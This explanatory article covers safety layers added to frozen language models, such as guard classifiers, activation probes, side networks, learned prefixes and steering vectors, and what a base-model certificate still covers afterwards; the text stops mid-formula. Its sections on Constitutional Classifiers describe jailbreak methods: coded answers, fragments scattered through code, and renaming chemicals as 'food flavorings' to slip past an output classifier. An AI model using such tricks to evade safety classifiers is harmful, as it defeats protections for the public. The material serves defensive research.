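# Adding safety layers to a frozen AI model without certifying the base model again

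## What is a safety layer, and what does a certificate of the base model cover?

A safety layer is a part that a developer adds to a trained AI model to make the whole system's output safer. It may block a request, replace an answer or shift the model's choice of words. The trained model is called the base model, and it is frozen if its learned numbers stay the same while the developer builds and uses the layer. Developers like this arrangement partly because they hope the base model's existing tests and approvals will remain valid. Whether they do depends on what stays the same and on what those tests and approvals covered.

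### What a language model computes

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then combines these lists in a long series of calculations using its weights, which are usually billions of numbers set during training. The intermediate results, called activations or internal representations, differ from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same.

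At the end of the series, the model has one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula converts the logits z into probabilities. The probability of token i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. If the vocabulary held only "Sure" and "Sorry", with logits 2 and 1, softmax would give them probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent.

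Training adjusts a model's weights, and freezing the model means that nobody adjusts them any further. A developer who trains an added part on a frozen model changes only the new part's weights. Anyone who has the base model's weight file can confirm that it has not changed by computing its hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, before and after training.

Suppose a pharmacy chain has a chat assistant on its website, and some customers ask it how much of a painkiller would be fatal. The chain puts a guard model, a separate classifier, in front of the assistant. The guard model gives each message a danger score, and a gate, in this case a threshold, decides whether the message reaches the assistant. If the score is below the threshold, the assistant answers as it did before. If the score is above it, the customer gets a fallback response with the number of a crisis line and an offer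 to speak to a pharmacist. A parent who asks what dose of paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler may get the same response, which is a false positive. Other safety layers read or alter the calculation inside the base model.

### Why developers leave the base model alone

The main alternative to a separate safety layer is to train safety into the model's weights. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in the Apple paper *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, explain that safe behaviour and general ability then depend on the same weights, so developers must retrain and redeploy the whole model when a new attack is discovered. With a separate layer, they can update safety behaviour without retraining the base model. They can also give different customers different layers. A tutoring service for children and a poison-control centre need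 nearly opposite policies, and both can run on the same base model.

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) compares LLMs with ordinary software, for which vendors ship small patches between major versions. It estimates that major model releases come once or twice a year, and in between, customers run models with known faults. Faster releases shorten the wait for fixes, but a customer who has built and tested a product on one model still has to test it on the next.

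Safety measures can also make a model less useful for ordinary tasks, a loss called the alignment tax. Krishna and colleagues measured it on Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training. Conventional safety fine-tuning cut the model's score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of how much usable help a model gives with forbidden requests, by 93 per cent. But the tuned model kept only 90 per cent of its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following. An added component that acted only on inputs flagged by a classifier achieved the same safety gain and kept 98 per cent of the MT-Bench score. These figures come from one small model, and the paper describes the tax as a particular problem for small models, so they are weak evidence of its size in the largest ones.

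### From cheap reuse to safety

The technique began as a way to avoid the expense of training a large model anew for every task. Researchers froze the model and trained something small instead. Krishna and colleagues describe the linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the frozen model's activations, as the simplest version. In 2019, Houlsby and colleagues published a better-known version that adds small trainable modules, called adapters, to language models. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds compact corrections inside the model's calculations, and prompt tuning puts learned vectors in front of the input. Side-tuning and its successor, ladder side-tuning (2022), run a small network next to the large one. The small network reads the large model's activations without changing them.

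Developers later fine-tuned whole language models into guard models for safety, such as Llama Guard in 2023, and researchers found that simple probes of a model's activations could detect harmful content. In 2025, Krishna and colleagues applied the ladder design to safety. It was again attractive because it needed little extra computation. The side network added less than 1 per cent to the base model's computation, whereas a separate guard model as large as the base added 100 per cent.

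This history matters for approvals because researchers invented most adapters to change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. They froze the weights to save resources, and nobody offered this as evidence that the behaviour had stayed the same.

### What "certification" can mean

Several different findings are called certification. The most formal is the EU's conformity assessment, which the AI Act requires for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or judge creditworthiness. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII* text, an independent assessor called a notified body examines the provider's technical documentation. It can demand more tests or run its own and, as a last resort, obtain access to the trained model and its parameters. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that gives the provider's name, the assessment's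 conclusions, any conditions of validity and the data needed to identify the system.

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), this regime is now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. One reason for the delay is that the harmonised standards are late. These are technical documents, and a system that meets them is presumed to conform to the regime's requirements. In January 2026 *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) described the standards as still under development, past their original 2025 target.

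A medical-device authorisation has a narrower scope, since a regulator permits one device for one stated use, such as software that flags suspected strokes on scans. Private schemes for health AI have developed alongside the regulators. Fierce Healthcare describes that market as fractured and reports that a once-touted plan for a nationwide network of assurance laboratories has been abandoned.

The usual document for general-purpose models is the system card, in which the developer reports its own tests at release. Developers judge the results against safety frameworks they write themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

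Outside evaluators can fill part of the gap. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents such assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, now sets conditions for independence, access and transparency. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the standard does not require access to the development process or the underlying code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for more rigorous assessment. According to Altiorem's summary, *Frontier AI auditing*, the paper concludes that no reliable mechanism yet exists for independently confirming frontier companies' safety and security claims.

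ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and companies can be certified against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that the certificate attests to a documented, audited process for handling AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

### No general certificate for base models

As of late 2026, neither the European Union nor California issues a general certificate that a base model is safe. EU law distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems, and conformity assessment applies to systems. *Recital 97*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the distinction is needed for legal certainty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, model providers must instead document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data.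 If the model poses systemic risk, they must also run adversarial tests, mitigate risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Commission's AI Office supervises providers by requesting information and investigating. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, some of them about safety, security and independent external evaluation, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself. A provider that satisfies the office has complied with the law but does not receive a certificate for the model.

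California's governor signed a law on 9 September 2026 that requires a state agency to develop, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers do not have to hire one, and the law expressly denies that it amounts to state endorsement of any AI system or model. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit against a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. CIO Dive reported that a companion law creates a registry of AI auditors. None of this applies to the rules in South Korea and China.

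A company that calls its base model "certified" must therefore mean something narrower, so the listener has to ask who certified the model and what they certified it as.

### What a certificate covers

Any finding about a model or system applies only to a particular version, purpose, test distribution (the range of inputs from which the testers drew) and set of properties, even if the document doesn't state them all. For example, an assessor might test one version of the pharmacy assistant on 2,000 questions from past chats and find that it gives correct doses when adults ask about non-prescription medicines. That finding doesn't cover prescription drugs, teenagers or whether the assistant leaks customers' addresses.

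A public model name is not enough to identify the version. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for keeping safety evidence current, records the model along with its prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources, memory, workflow, data, controls and monitoring, and the name fixes none of these additional items. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) call an identifier stable over a context, such as a period or a region, if it leads to the same configuration every time it is observed in that context. They made 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, using a code that OpenAI attaches to responses to mark the configuration behind them. No name was stable enough to support a safety claim, including the dated snapshots that customers use to keep a version fixed. A later user therefore cannot tell whether they are using the system the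 evaluators tested. The result does not show that the answers changed, because a new code can reflect a change of hardware or serving software.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, did find changed answers. The study asked models from five providers whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. It repeated the exercise over 13 months, using 248,400 queries. One model was still available under the same identifier a year later. It still favoured graduates of elite universities, but only about four fifths as strongly, and its overall pattern of bias differed significantly. Facchini saw only the outputs, so the provider may have changed the weights, a default setting or a safety filter. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, about the period over which this model's answers changed.

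The test distribution may also be unrepresentative. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites a finding that changing a prompt's formatting but not its meaning switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 per cent. A safer reading is that a pass on one style of prompt is weak evidence about another, though the paper treats the finding as definitive proof that benchmark tests can certify unsafe systems.

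### Three separate claims

Discussions of safety layers often run three claims together:

1. The weights are unchanged: the base model's learned numbers are the same as before.
2. The behaviour is unchanged: the same input leads to the same answer, or to the same probabilities over answers.
3. The earlier approval still applies: the evidence behind it still supports its conclusions about the system now in use.

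A side network can change a system's output without changing the base model's weights or its activations for the same input. In the earlier example, the base model produces logits of 2 for "Sure" and 1 for "Sorry", which give "Sorry" a probability of 27 per cent. Suppose a developer adds a side network of the kind Krishna and colleagues built, which produces its own logits, here 0 and 4, and the system averages the two sets. The averages are 1 and 2.5, and softmax now gives "Sorry" a probability of 82 per cent.

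The patch that Arif and colleagues trained deliberately changes a model's answers without changing its weights. It consists of 50 learned vectors placed in front of the user's text, and it adds 0.003 per cent more parameters to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The frozen models produced markedly less toxic text with the patch than without it. A developer could truthfully report that the weights had not changed, but nobody could learn from that report how the model now answers.

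A claim about "behaviour" also needs to specify whether it means the base model or the whole system. The pharmacy's base model would still answer every question as it did before the guard model was added, but customers can't reach it directly, and what they receive has changed. Average scores can hide such changes. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) notes that an update can break behaviour users relied on even when overall accuracy improves.

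Suppose the assessor approved the assistant because it answered 1,900 of the 2,000 test questions correctly, or 95 per cent, when the requirement was 92 per cent. The new guard model blocks 100 harmless test questions that the assistant had answered correctly. The system now answers 1,800 correctly, or 90 per cent, so it fails the requirement even though none of the assistant's weights have changed.

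A certificate may lapse even though the system's answers have not changed, either because it reaches its expiry date or because the owner puts the system to a new purpose. It can also remain valid after a real change in behaviour. Under Annex VII, a provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate.

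## What kinds of safety layer are there, and how do they work?

Developers have built safety layers for every stage between a question and its answer, and the stage largely determines which parts of the base model's calculation a layer can change. A classifier that only reads text changes none of it, whereas an adapter that adds numbers partway through changes almost every later result.

### Guard models that read the text

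*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate version of the pharmacy's guard model, built by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It consists of two language models that Anthropic fine-tuned (trained further on examples of one task) to act as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt before the base model begins to answer. The output classifier reads the answer as the base model produces it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the program stops the answer.

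The output classifier doesn't receive the question, so a user could try to get past it by asking for a coded answer. Anthropic therefore trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code, as well as openly dangerous ones.

Training the classifiers begins with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications but restricts help with acquiring or purifying controlled chemicals. A language model not trained to refuse writes questions and answers in each category. Software then translates and paraphrases them and wraps them in known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The developers also add harmless conversations so that the classifiers don't learn to block too much. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new training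 data.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. The attackers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours by the paper's estimate, and nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic traced one apparent success to a programming error that let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. An assessor would therefore have to test both the classifiers and the code that connects them to the base model.

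An improved version guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. It blocked 95 per cent of automated jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, while the unguarded model blocked 14 per cent. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 customer conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the computation per answer. Refusals depend heavily on the rules. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader rules from the red-teaming test, the false-positive rate on customer traffic was about 1.74 per cent.

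### Cheaper guards that also read activations

Attackers later exploited the gap between the two classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one attack that scattered fragments of a forbidden question through a computer program and told the base model to reassemble them. Another made the base model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that checked it without the question. Such attacks also make the base model less capable. Two attacks of this kind cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 49 per cent and 32 per cent.

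Anthropic's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. Per attempt, attackers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often as in the older pair, but it took 50 per cent more computation to run. To reduce this, the developers arranged classifiers in a cascade, where the first screens every exchange using little computation and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. A false alarm at the first stage wastes some computation but doesn't block the user, so the developers can set that stage's threshold low.

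In the production system, the stage that uses less compute is a linear probe of the base model's activations. It computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations for the current token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The base model has already computed h, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe of every layer in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

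Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole conversations, while the probe must give a score after every token. A harmless conversation and a harmful one may begin with the same words. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give their shared beginning a probability of harm near 50 per cent. The developers gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it.

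They then ran the system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", a trial in which a system processes real requests without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second classifier. For those exchanges, the final score was 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system marked 0.05 per cent of all requests to be refused, and it used 3.5 per cent as much computation as the earlier two-classifier system. If the earlier system increased the base model's computation by roughly 23.7 per cent, the figure Sharma and colleagues measured, the new one increases it by less than 1 per cent, though the two papers used different classifiers.

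Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. But their own rebuilt version of the old design refused 0.073 per cent of production traffic, so the new design accounts for only a small part of the drop. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new design, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one, but one finding is too few to estimate the true rate reliably. They found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours.

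A safety layer that combines a text classifier with a probe is a hybrid. An operator can put a text classifier in front of almost any language model, including one they can reach only over the internet. A probe needs access to the base model's activations and works only with the model it was trained for.

### Side networks that read activations

A side network is a more powerful way to read activations than a linear probe. Unlike a separate guard model, it can use the base model's representation of a text instead of having to develop its own. Krishna and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model. They built a separate guard with 25 million parameters and a ladder side network of the same size, which received the base model's activations at every layer. For comparison, they fine-tuned a full 7-billion-parameter copy of the base model as a guard.

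The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen bad example a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Classifier | Hate speech | Unsafe prompts | Unsafe answers | Unsupported claims in summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard, 25M | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
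| Ladder side network, 25M | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate guard, 7B | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The small guard did little better than guessing at spotting unsupported claims, which requires comparing two texts. A network of the same size that used the base model's activations almost matched the 7-billion-parameter guard. Krishna and colleagues don't claim that this network is better than the large guard on unsafe prompts and answers, because they may not have found the best way to train the large guard.

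*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) uses a side network to repair models that have lost some of their safety during fine-tuning, so the base model here is the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning a model to answer trivia or sort news articles often makes it more likely to help with harmful requests, even if the new examples are harmless. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful answers from below 5 per cent to between 19 and 31 per cent, depending on the model and the benchmark.

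The side network has 12 layers, each a quarter as wide as the base model's. Together they add 3 to 4 per cent to the parameters of a model with 7 or 8 billion. Each side layer receives a mixture of two things:

input = μ · (reduced base activations) + (1 − μ) · (output of the previous side layer)

The number μ lies between 0 and 1 and differs from layer to layer. After the last layer, the side network averages its results over all tokens of the prompt and converts the average into one danger score. If the score is 0.5 or more, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the base model writes the answer without the side network.

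Normally a developer would have to train a new side network for every fine-tuned model. Aliev and colleagues instead trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Its input is a "fingerprint" of the fine-tuned model, which consists of the average activations at each layer over 50 sample prompts. It produces a matching side network in less than a minute on one processor. To get examples of good side networks for training the hypernetwork, the researchers fine-tuned each base model on 22 datasets and trained a side network for each version. They held back four versions for testing, and did this with three different sets of four.

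On all 12 held-back versions of both Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, the rate of harmful answers fell below 1 per cent. Average accuracy on the ordinary tasks fell from 73.0 to 72.8 per cent for Qwen and from 69.3 to 68.5 per cent for LLaMA, but accuracy on some tasks fell further. On AG News, where the model sorts articles into subjects such as sport and business, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 94.1 to 90.6 per cent. Prompts below the threshold get the unmodified model's answer, so the 3.5-point loss almost certainly comes from harmless articles that the side network sent to refusal. It may classify reports of wars and bombings as dangerous.

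Aliev and colleagues also showed that a low harm rate means little on its own. When they left out the part of the training that penalises wrong decisions on harmless prompts, the harm rate on four LLaMA versions fell from 0.1 per cent to zero, but average accuracy fell from 61.6 to 48.9 per cent.

On two benchmarks that neither system's test setup had used for training, the side network missed almost no harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 4, a separate guard with 12 billion parameters, missed 6.5 and 6.7 per cent. But the benchmarks are fixed lists of harmful prompts, so they don't test attacks designed to fool the side network. The side network also scores only the prompt, so it can't stop an answer that turns harmful halfway through.

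### Layers that mix output scores

Krishna and colleagues' Disentangled Safety Adapters can do more than classify. In their second use, a side network produces its own logits for the next token, and the system combines them with the base model's:

p = softmax[λ · z_base + (1 − λ) · z_adapter]

Here z_base and z_adapter are the two lists of logits, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the base model's share. At λ = 1, the output is exactly the base model's. At λ = 0, only the adapter's logits are used, although the adapter still computes them from the base model's activations.

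In the earlier example, the base model alone (λ = 1) gave "Sorry" a probability of 27 per cent, and averaging the two sets of logits (λ = 0.5) raised it to 82 per cent. The probability would be 50 per cent at λ = 0.8 and 98 per cent at λ = 0. An operator can change λ for each request without retraining. Earlier researchers blended a safety-trained model with its original in the same way, but they had to run two full models.

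The base model's activations for a given text stay the same, but the adapter changes which token comes next, and the base model then continues from a different text.

The adapter was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the weights to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected answer to the same prompt. The base model was Zephyr-7B. The first adapter had to generate the whole answer and wrote poorly. A second version learned to correct the base model's logits, with λ fixed at 0.5 during training. At its best setting, it cut the StrongREJECT score for help with forbidden requests by 45 per cent and kept 91 per cent of the MT-Bench score. Lower values of λ quickly damaged the model's writing.

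Krishna and colleagues improved the result by adding a gate. One side network classifies the prompt and sets λ to 1 if the prompt looks safe. Otherwise, it sets λ lower and the safety adapter acts. Because ordinary prompts no longer reach the adapter, the researchers could set λ to 0 for the dangerous ones. This system achieved the 93 per cent cut reported earlier, with a smaller alignment tax than ordinary LoRA safety training. The two side networks together added less than 2 per cent to the computation.

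Part of the 93 per cent may reflect poor writing rather than good refusals. StrongREJECT gives a low score to any unhelpful answer to a forbidden request, as the paper notes when discussing its first adapter. The second adapter also wrote badly at low λ. A third design avoids much of this problem by fine-tuning copies of the base model's last two layers and using their logits, so it starts out writing as well as the base model. Without a gate, it cut the StrongREJECT score by 86 per cent and kept 92 per cent of the MT-Bench score, with about 6 per cent extra computation. With the gate, it cut the StrongREJECT score by 83 per cent, with no measurable loss on MT-Bench.

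All these results come from one model with 7 billion parameters. Krishna and colleagues combined no more than two adapters at a time, and their smallest ones didn't match direct fine-tuning without a gate. They also acknowledge that the gated system depends on the accuracy of its classifier. If the classifier mistakes a dangerous prompt for a safe one, λ stays at 1 and the user gets the base model's answer with no added protection.

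### Learned prefixes

The patch that Arif and colleagues trained adds 50 learned vectors, or lists of numbers, before the vectors for the user's text at the start of the calculation. The learned vectors don't have to correspond to words. On LLaMA-2, each one has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has about 205,000 in total.

The 50 vectors are a small addition, but they can change an answer because they come before everything else. At every layer, the model updates the numbers for each token (its activations) using those of the tokens before it, so the vectors can influence every later token. Arif and colleagues emphasise that the prefix leaves the model's internal layers unmodified, which is true of the weights and architecture but not of the activations for the user's text.

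Training requires a safer model to imitate. The developers need only its answers, not its weights, so it can be another company's product. They first train the prefix to make the base model reproduce the safer model's answers word for word. In the next stage they use DPO, with the safer model's answer as the preferred one and the base model's own answer as the rejected one. For each pair, they calculate

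r = log[p_patched(good) / p_base(good)] − log[p_patched(bad) / p_base(bad)]

Training increases r, which measures how much more the patched model favours the good answer over the bad one than the unpatched model does. The developers discard pairs in which the two answers are about equally risky or even the better answer is unsafe. Imitation alone kept the text fluent but made it only slightly safer, and DPO alone made it safer but less fluent.

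The method reduced toxic language, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests. Arif and colleagues tested compliance in Gemma2-9B, LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B on 320 prompts, and the patched models resisted harmful requests about as well as their safer teacher models.

Combining patches was much harder, which weakens the comparison with software. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the toxicity patch cut the share of prompts that produced any from 100 to 43 per cent. Averaging it with a patch against gender bias returned the rate to 100 per cent. Freezing the toxicity patch and training a bias patch to run alongside it gave a rate of 83 per cent. The best approach, training one patch on both problems in turn while mixing in old examples, gave 58 per cent. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that simple concatenation combines specialist patches.

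### Adapters and steering vectors inside the model

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights, or matrices. If x is the list entering such a step and W is the matrix, the result is Wx. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A:

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they hold 131,072 weights, or 0.8 per cent of the number in W. In general, A and B hold r(d_in + d_out) weights, where r is the rank and d_in and d_out are the lengths of the lists that enter and leave the step.

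At rank 1, A is a single row and B a single column. Ax is then one number that measures how strongly a certain pattern is present in x, and the adapter adds B, multiplied by that number, to the result. A safety adapter might learn a pattern common in dangerous requests and add something that makes refusal more likely. But the pattern is seldom completely absent from a harmless request, and the adapter has no built-in gate to switch it off, so it usually changes the calculation a little there too.

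A developer can keep BA separate or add it to W once and store the sum. This choice explains why two papers report different overheads for LoRA. In a test on LLaMA-2-7B, Arif and colleagues measured 24 per cent overhead when running the model with a rank-16 LoRA, compared with 2.5 per cent for their prefix. Krishna and colleagues count no overhead for LoRA, which is correct once the developer has merged it. But merging changes the weight file and its hash, so the base model is no longer frozen in the sense used here. In Arif and colleagues' test, the rank-16 LoRA reduced toxicity by 73 per cent and the prefix by 69 per cent. A rank-1 LoRA also achieved 69 per cent, with about 12 times as many parameters as the prefix.

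*SafeGene*, by Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), also addresses the loss of safety after fine-tuning, but uses LoRA where HyperSafe uses a side network. The researchers take a well-behaved model and slightly damage the safety of a copy. They attach LoRA matrices to every layer of the copy and train them to restore the original's behaviour. In each layer, the product of these matrices, BA, then contains the difference between the damaged copy and the original.

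Some layers contribute little to safety or interfere with ordinary tasks. For each layer, the researchers therefore measure the average size of the activations on harmful and on harmless text, and subtract a multiple of the second from the first. They keep the layers with the highest results, about 70 per cent of them in the best setting. They can then add the selected corrections to any fine-tuned model with the same architecture:

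W_new = W_fine-tuned + α · BA

Each layer has its own α, which starts at 1. The developer adjusts only these few numbers, using a small set of safety examples. A penalty keeps each α close to 1 unless a larger change improves results on those examples.

Wang and colleagues tested this on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for four tasks. Fine-tuning had raised the average share of harmful prompts that succeeded from 32.2 to 39.9 per cent, and the adapter reduced it to 28.4 per cent. Average task accuracy barely changed, from 90.06 to 90.12 per cent, but one of the 20 combinations of model and task gained almost six points, while the other 19 lost a quarter of a point on average.

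The measured success rate of attacks depends greatly on which model judges the answers. For the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the main judge, a moderation model called Beaver-dam-7B, rated about 43 per cent of attacks as successful. A second model, judging a sample of 2,400 answers, rated only 80, or 3 per cent, as successful. With the adapter, the figures fell to about 32 per cent and 11 answers, which are reductions of about a quarter and six sevenths.

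For the same reason, we can't conclude from the headline numbers that HyperSafe's side network is far safer than this adapter. Both papers tested an instruction-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on BeaverTails, a set of harmful prompts, with Beaver-dam-7B as the judge. But before any fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues measured a failure rate of 41 per cent, while Aliev and colleagues measured 4 per cent. The papers must differ in their prompts or settings, so their results aren't directly comparable.

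Wang and colleagues also note that they tested only single text questions, not long conversations, tool use or attacks in several languages, and that an adapter made for one architecture doesn't fit another. They advise developers to check that improving safety hasn't made the model refuse too often.

A steering vector is simpler still. A developer runs the base model on two sets of prompts, for example questions about fatal doses of painkillers and questions about normal doses. At a chosen layer, the developer averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other. The difference, v, is a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt. While the model is answering, the program adds a multiple of it to the activations at that layer:

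h_new = h + α · v

If the averages were (5, 1) and (2, 3), v would be (3, −2). With α = 0.5, an activation of (4, 4) would become (5.5, 3). The later layers then process the prompt as if it were more like a question about a fatal dose, which may make a refusal more likely. Unlike a LoRA correction, the addition is the same for every prompt.

Krishna and colleagues describe a practical difficulty with steering only on dangerous prompts. The classifiers that detect danger often work best on activations from the base model's later layers, but steering changes the activations. The program must therefore run the model once without steering to classify the prompt, then again with steering, which adds considerable computation. The researchers' own adapters avoid the second run because the classifier and the safety adapter both read the original activations without changing them.

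### What each design reads, changes and costs

Removing a layer at once means switching it off for the next request without retraining. Programs usually store the activations for earlier text in a conversation to save time. If the removed layer altered those activations, the program must compute them again for any conversation in progress. The overhead figures below come from different models and measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

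| Kind of layer | What it reads | What it changes | Reported cost | Removable at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Prompt, answer or both, as text | Whether the user gets the answer | 23.7% more computation (Sharma and colleagues) | Yes |
| Probe backed by a guard model | Base activations, then text | Whether the user gets the answer | 3.5% of the older guard system's cost (Cunningham and colleagues) | Yes |
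| Side network with refusal | Base activations for the prompt | Whether the user gets an answer or a refusal | 3–4% more parameters (Aliev and colleagues) | Yes |
| Mixed output scores | Base activations | Probabilities of the next token | Under 2% more computation for the gated version (Krishna and colleagues) | Yes, by setting λ to 1 |
| Learned prefix | Nothing; it is the same for every prompt | Activations and probabilities for all later text | 0.003% more parameters, 2.5% higher running cost (Arif and colleagues) | Yes |
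| LoRA adapter | Activations entering each adapted step | Activations from that step onwards | 24% higher running cost at rank 16 if separate (Arif and colleagues); none if merged | Yes if separate; if merged, only by reloading the original weights |
| Steering vector | Nothing, unless a classifier controls it | Activations from the chosen layer onwards | One addition per token at each chosen layer; an extra run if a classifier controls it | Yes |

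## When does the base model's behaviour stay the same?

Most of these designs leave the base model's weights unchanged, but they preserve its behaviour to very different degrees. With a guard model or a gated side network, a developer can claim that the user gets exactly the base model's output whenever the layer is inactive. A learned prefix or an ungated LoRA adapter acts on every input, so its developer can claim only that outputs are similar on average, for instance by showing that a test score has barely changed. The claim of identical outputs is stronger, but somebody still has to find out which inputs leave the layer inactive.

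### Exact preservation behind a closed gate

*Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear account of identical outputs, although the work has nothing to do with safety. It describes adding audio and thermal images to an embedding model, which turns a text, image or video into a list of numbers. A search engine finds related items by looking for similar lists. Companies compute these lists once and store them. If an update changes the model's output for text, the stored lists no longer match the new ones, and the company has to compute them all again.

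The researchers attached a small adapter, A, to each of the base model's 28 layers. If h is the list of activations leaving a layer, the program computes

h_new = h + A(h), if the input is audio

h_new = h, if it is not

When the gate is closed, the program returns h before doing any of the adapter's arithmetic. It therefore carries out the same operations as the original model, on the same weights and in the same order, so the output is identical to the last bit. This holds however long developers train the adapter, because the program never uses the adapter's weights on text.

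Tonmoy and colleagues stress that the program must skip the adapter rather than multiply its output by zero. Mathematically, h + 0 · A(h) equals h, but the computer still does the extra arithmetic, and if A(h) has overflowed to infinity, the result is NaN (not a number). The formula for Krishna and colleagues' safety adapters also multiplies the adapter's logits by zero at λ = 1, so a developer who wants an exact guarantee should make the program skip that multiplication.

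In tests with the audio and thermal adapters both attached, the outputs for text, images and video were identical to the base model's. With the thermal gate open, the output for a thermal image differed from the base model's by up to 0.10, which confirms the adapter was working. The guarantee of identical outputs depends on both versions running with the same numerical precision, software and batch of requests. The researchers tested it on only one family of base models.

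A developer could put a safety adapter or a steering vector behind the same kind of gate. HyperSafe's side network already leaves the fine-tuned model to answer alone when the danger score is low. But deciding when to open a safety gate is much harder, because the decision depends on whether a request's content is dangerous. In the embedding program, the developer marks an input as audio by calling a separate function. Thermal images also have to be marked, because the model can't distinguish them from ordinary images. A safety gate will sometimes open for a harmless request, and the user then loses an answer that the base model would have given. Adding audio to the embedding model didn't carry this risk, because the model had no existing audio behaviour to lose.

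An embedding model also returns one result per input. A language model generates its answer token by token, so the answer is identical to the base model's only if the gate stays closed until the end.

### Passing or replacing an answer

Many safety layers either pass the base model's answer unchanged or replace it. For these layers, a short calculation shows what can get worse. The user receives either the base answer or the replacement, never both, so the system's failure rate is a sum of two parts:

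P(system fails) = P(base answer fails and passes) + P(replacement fails and is used)

Without the layer, the failure rate would be

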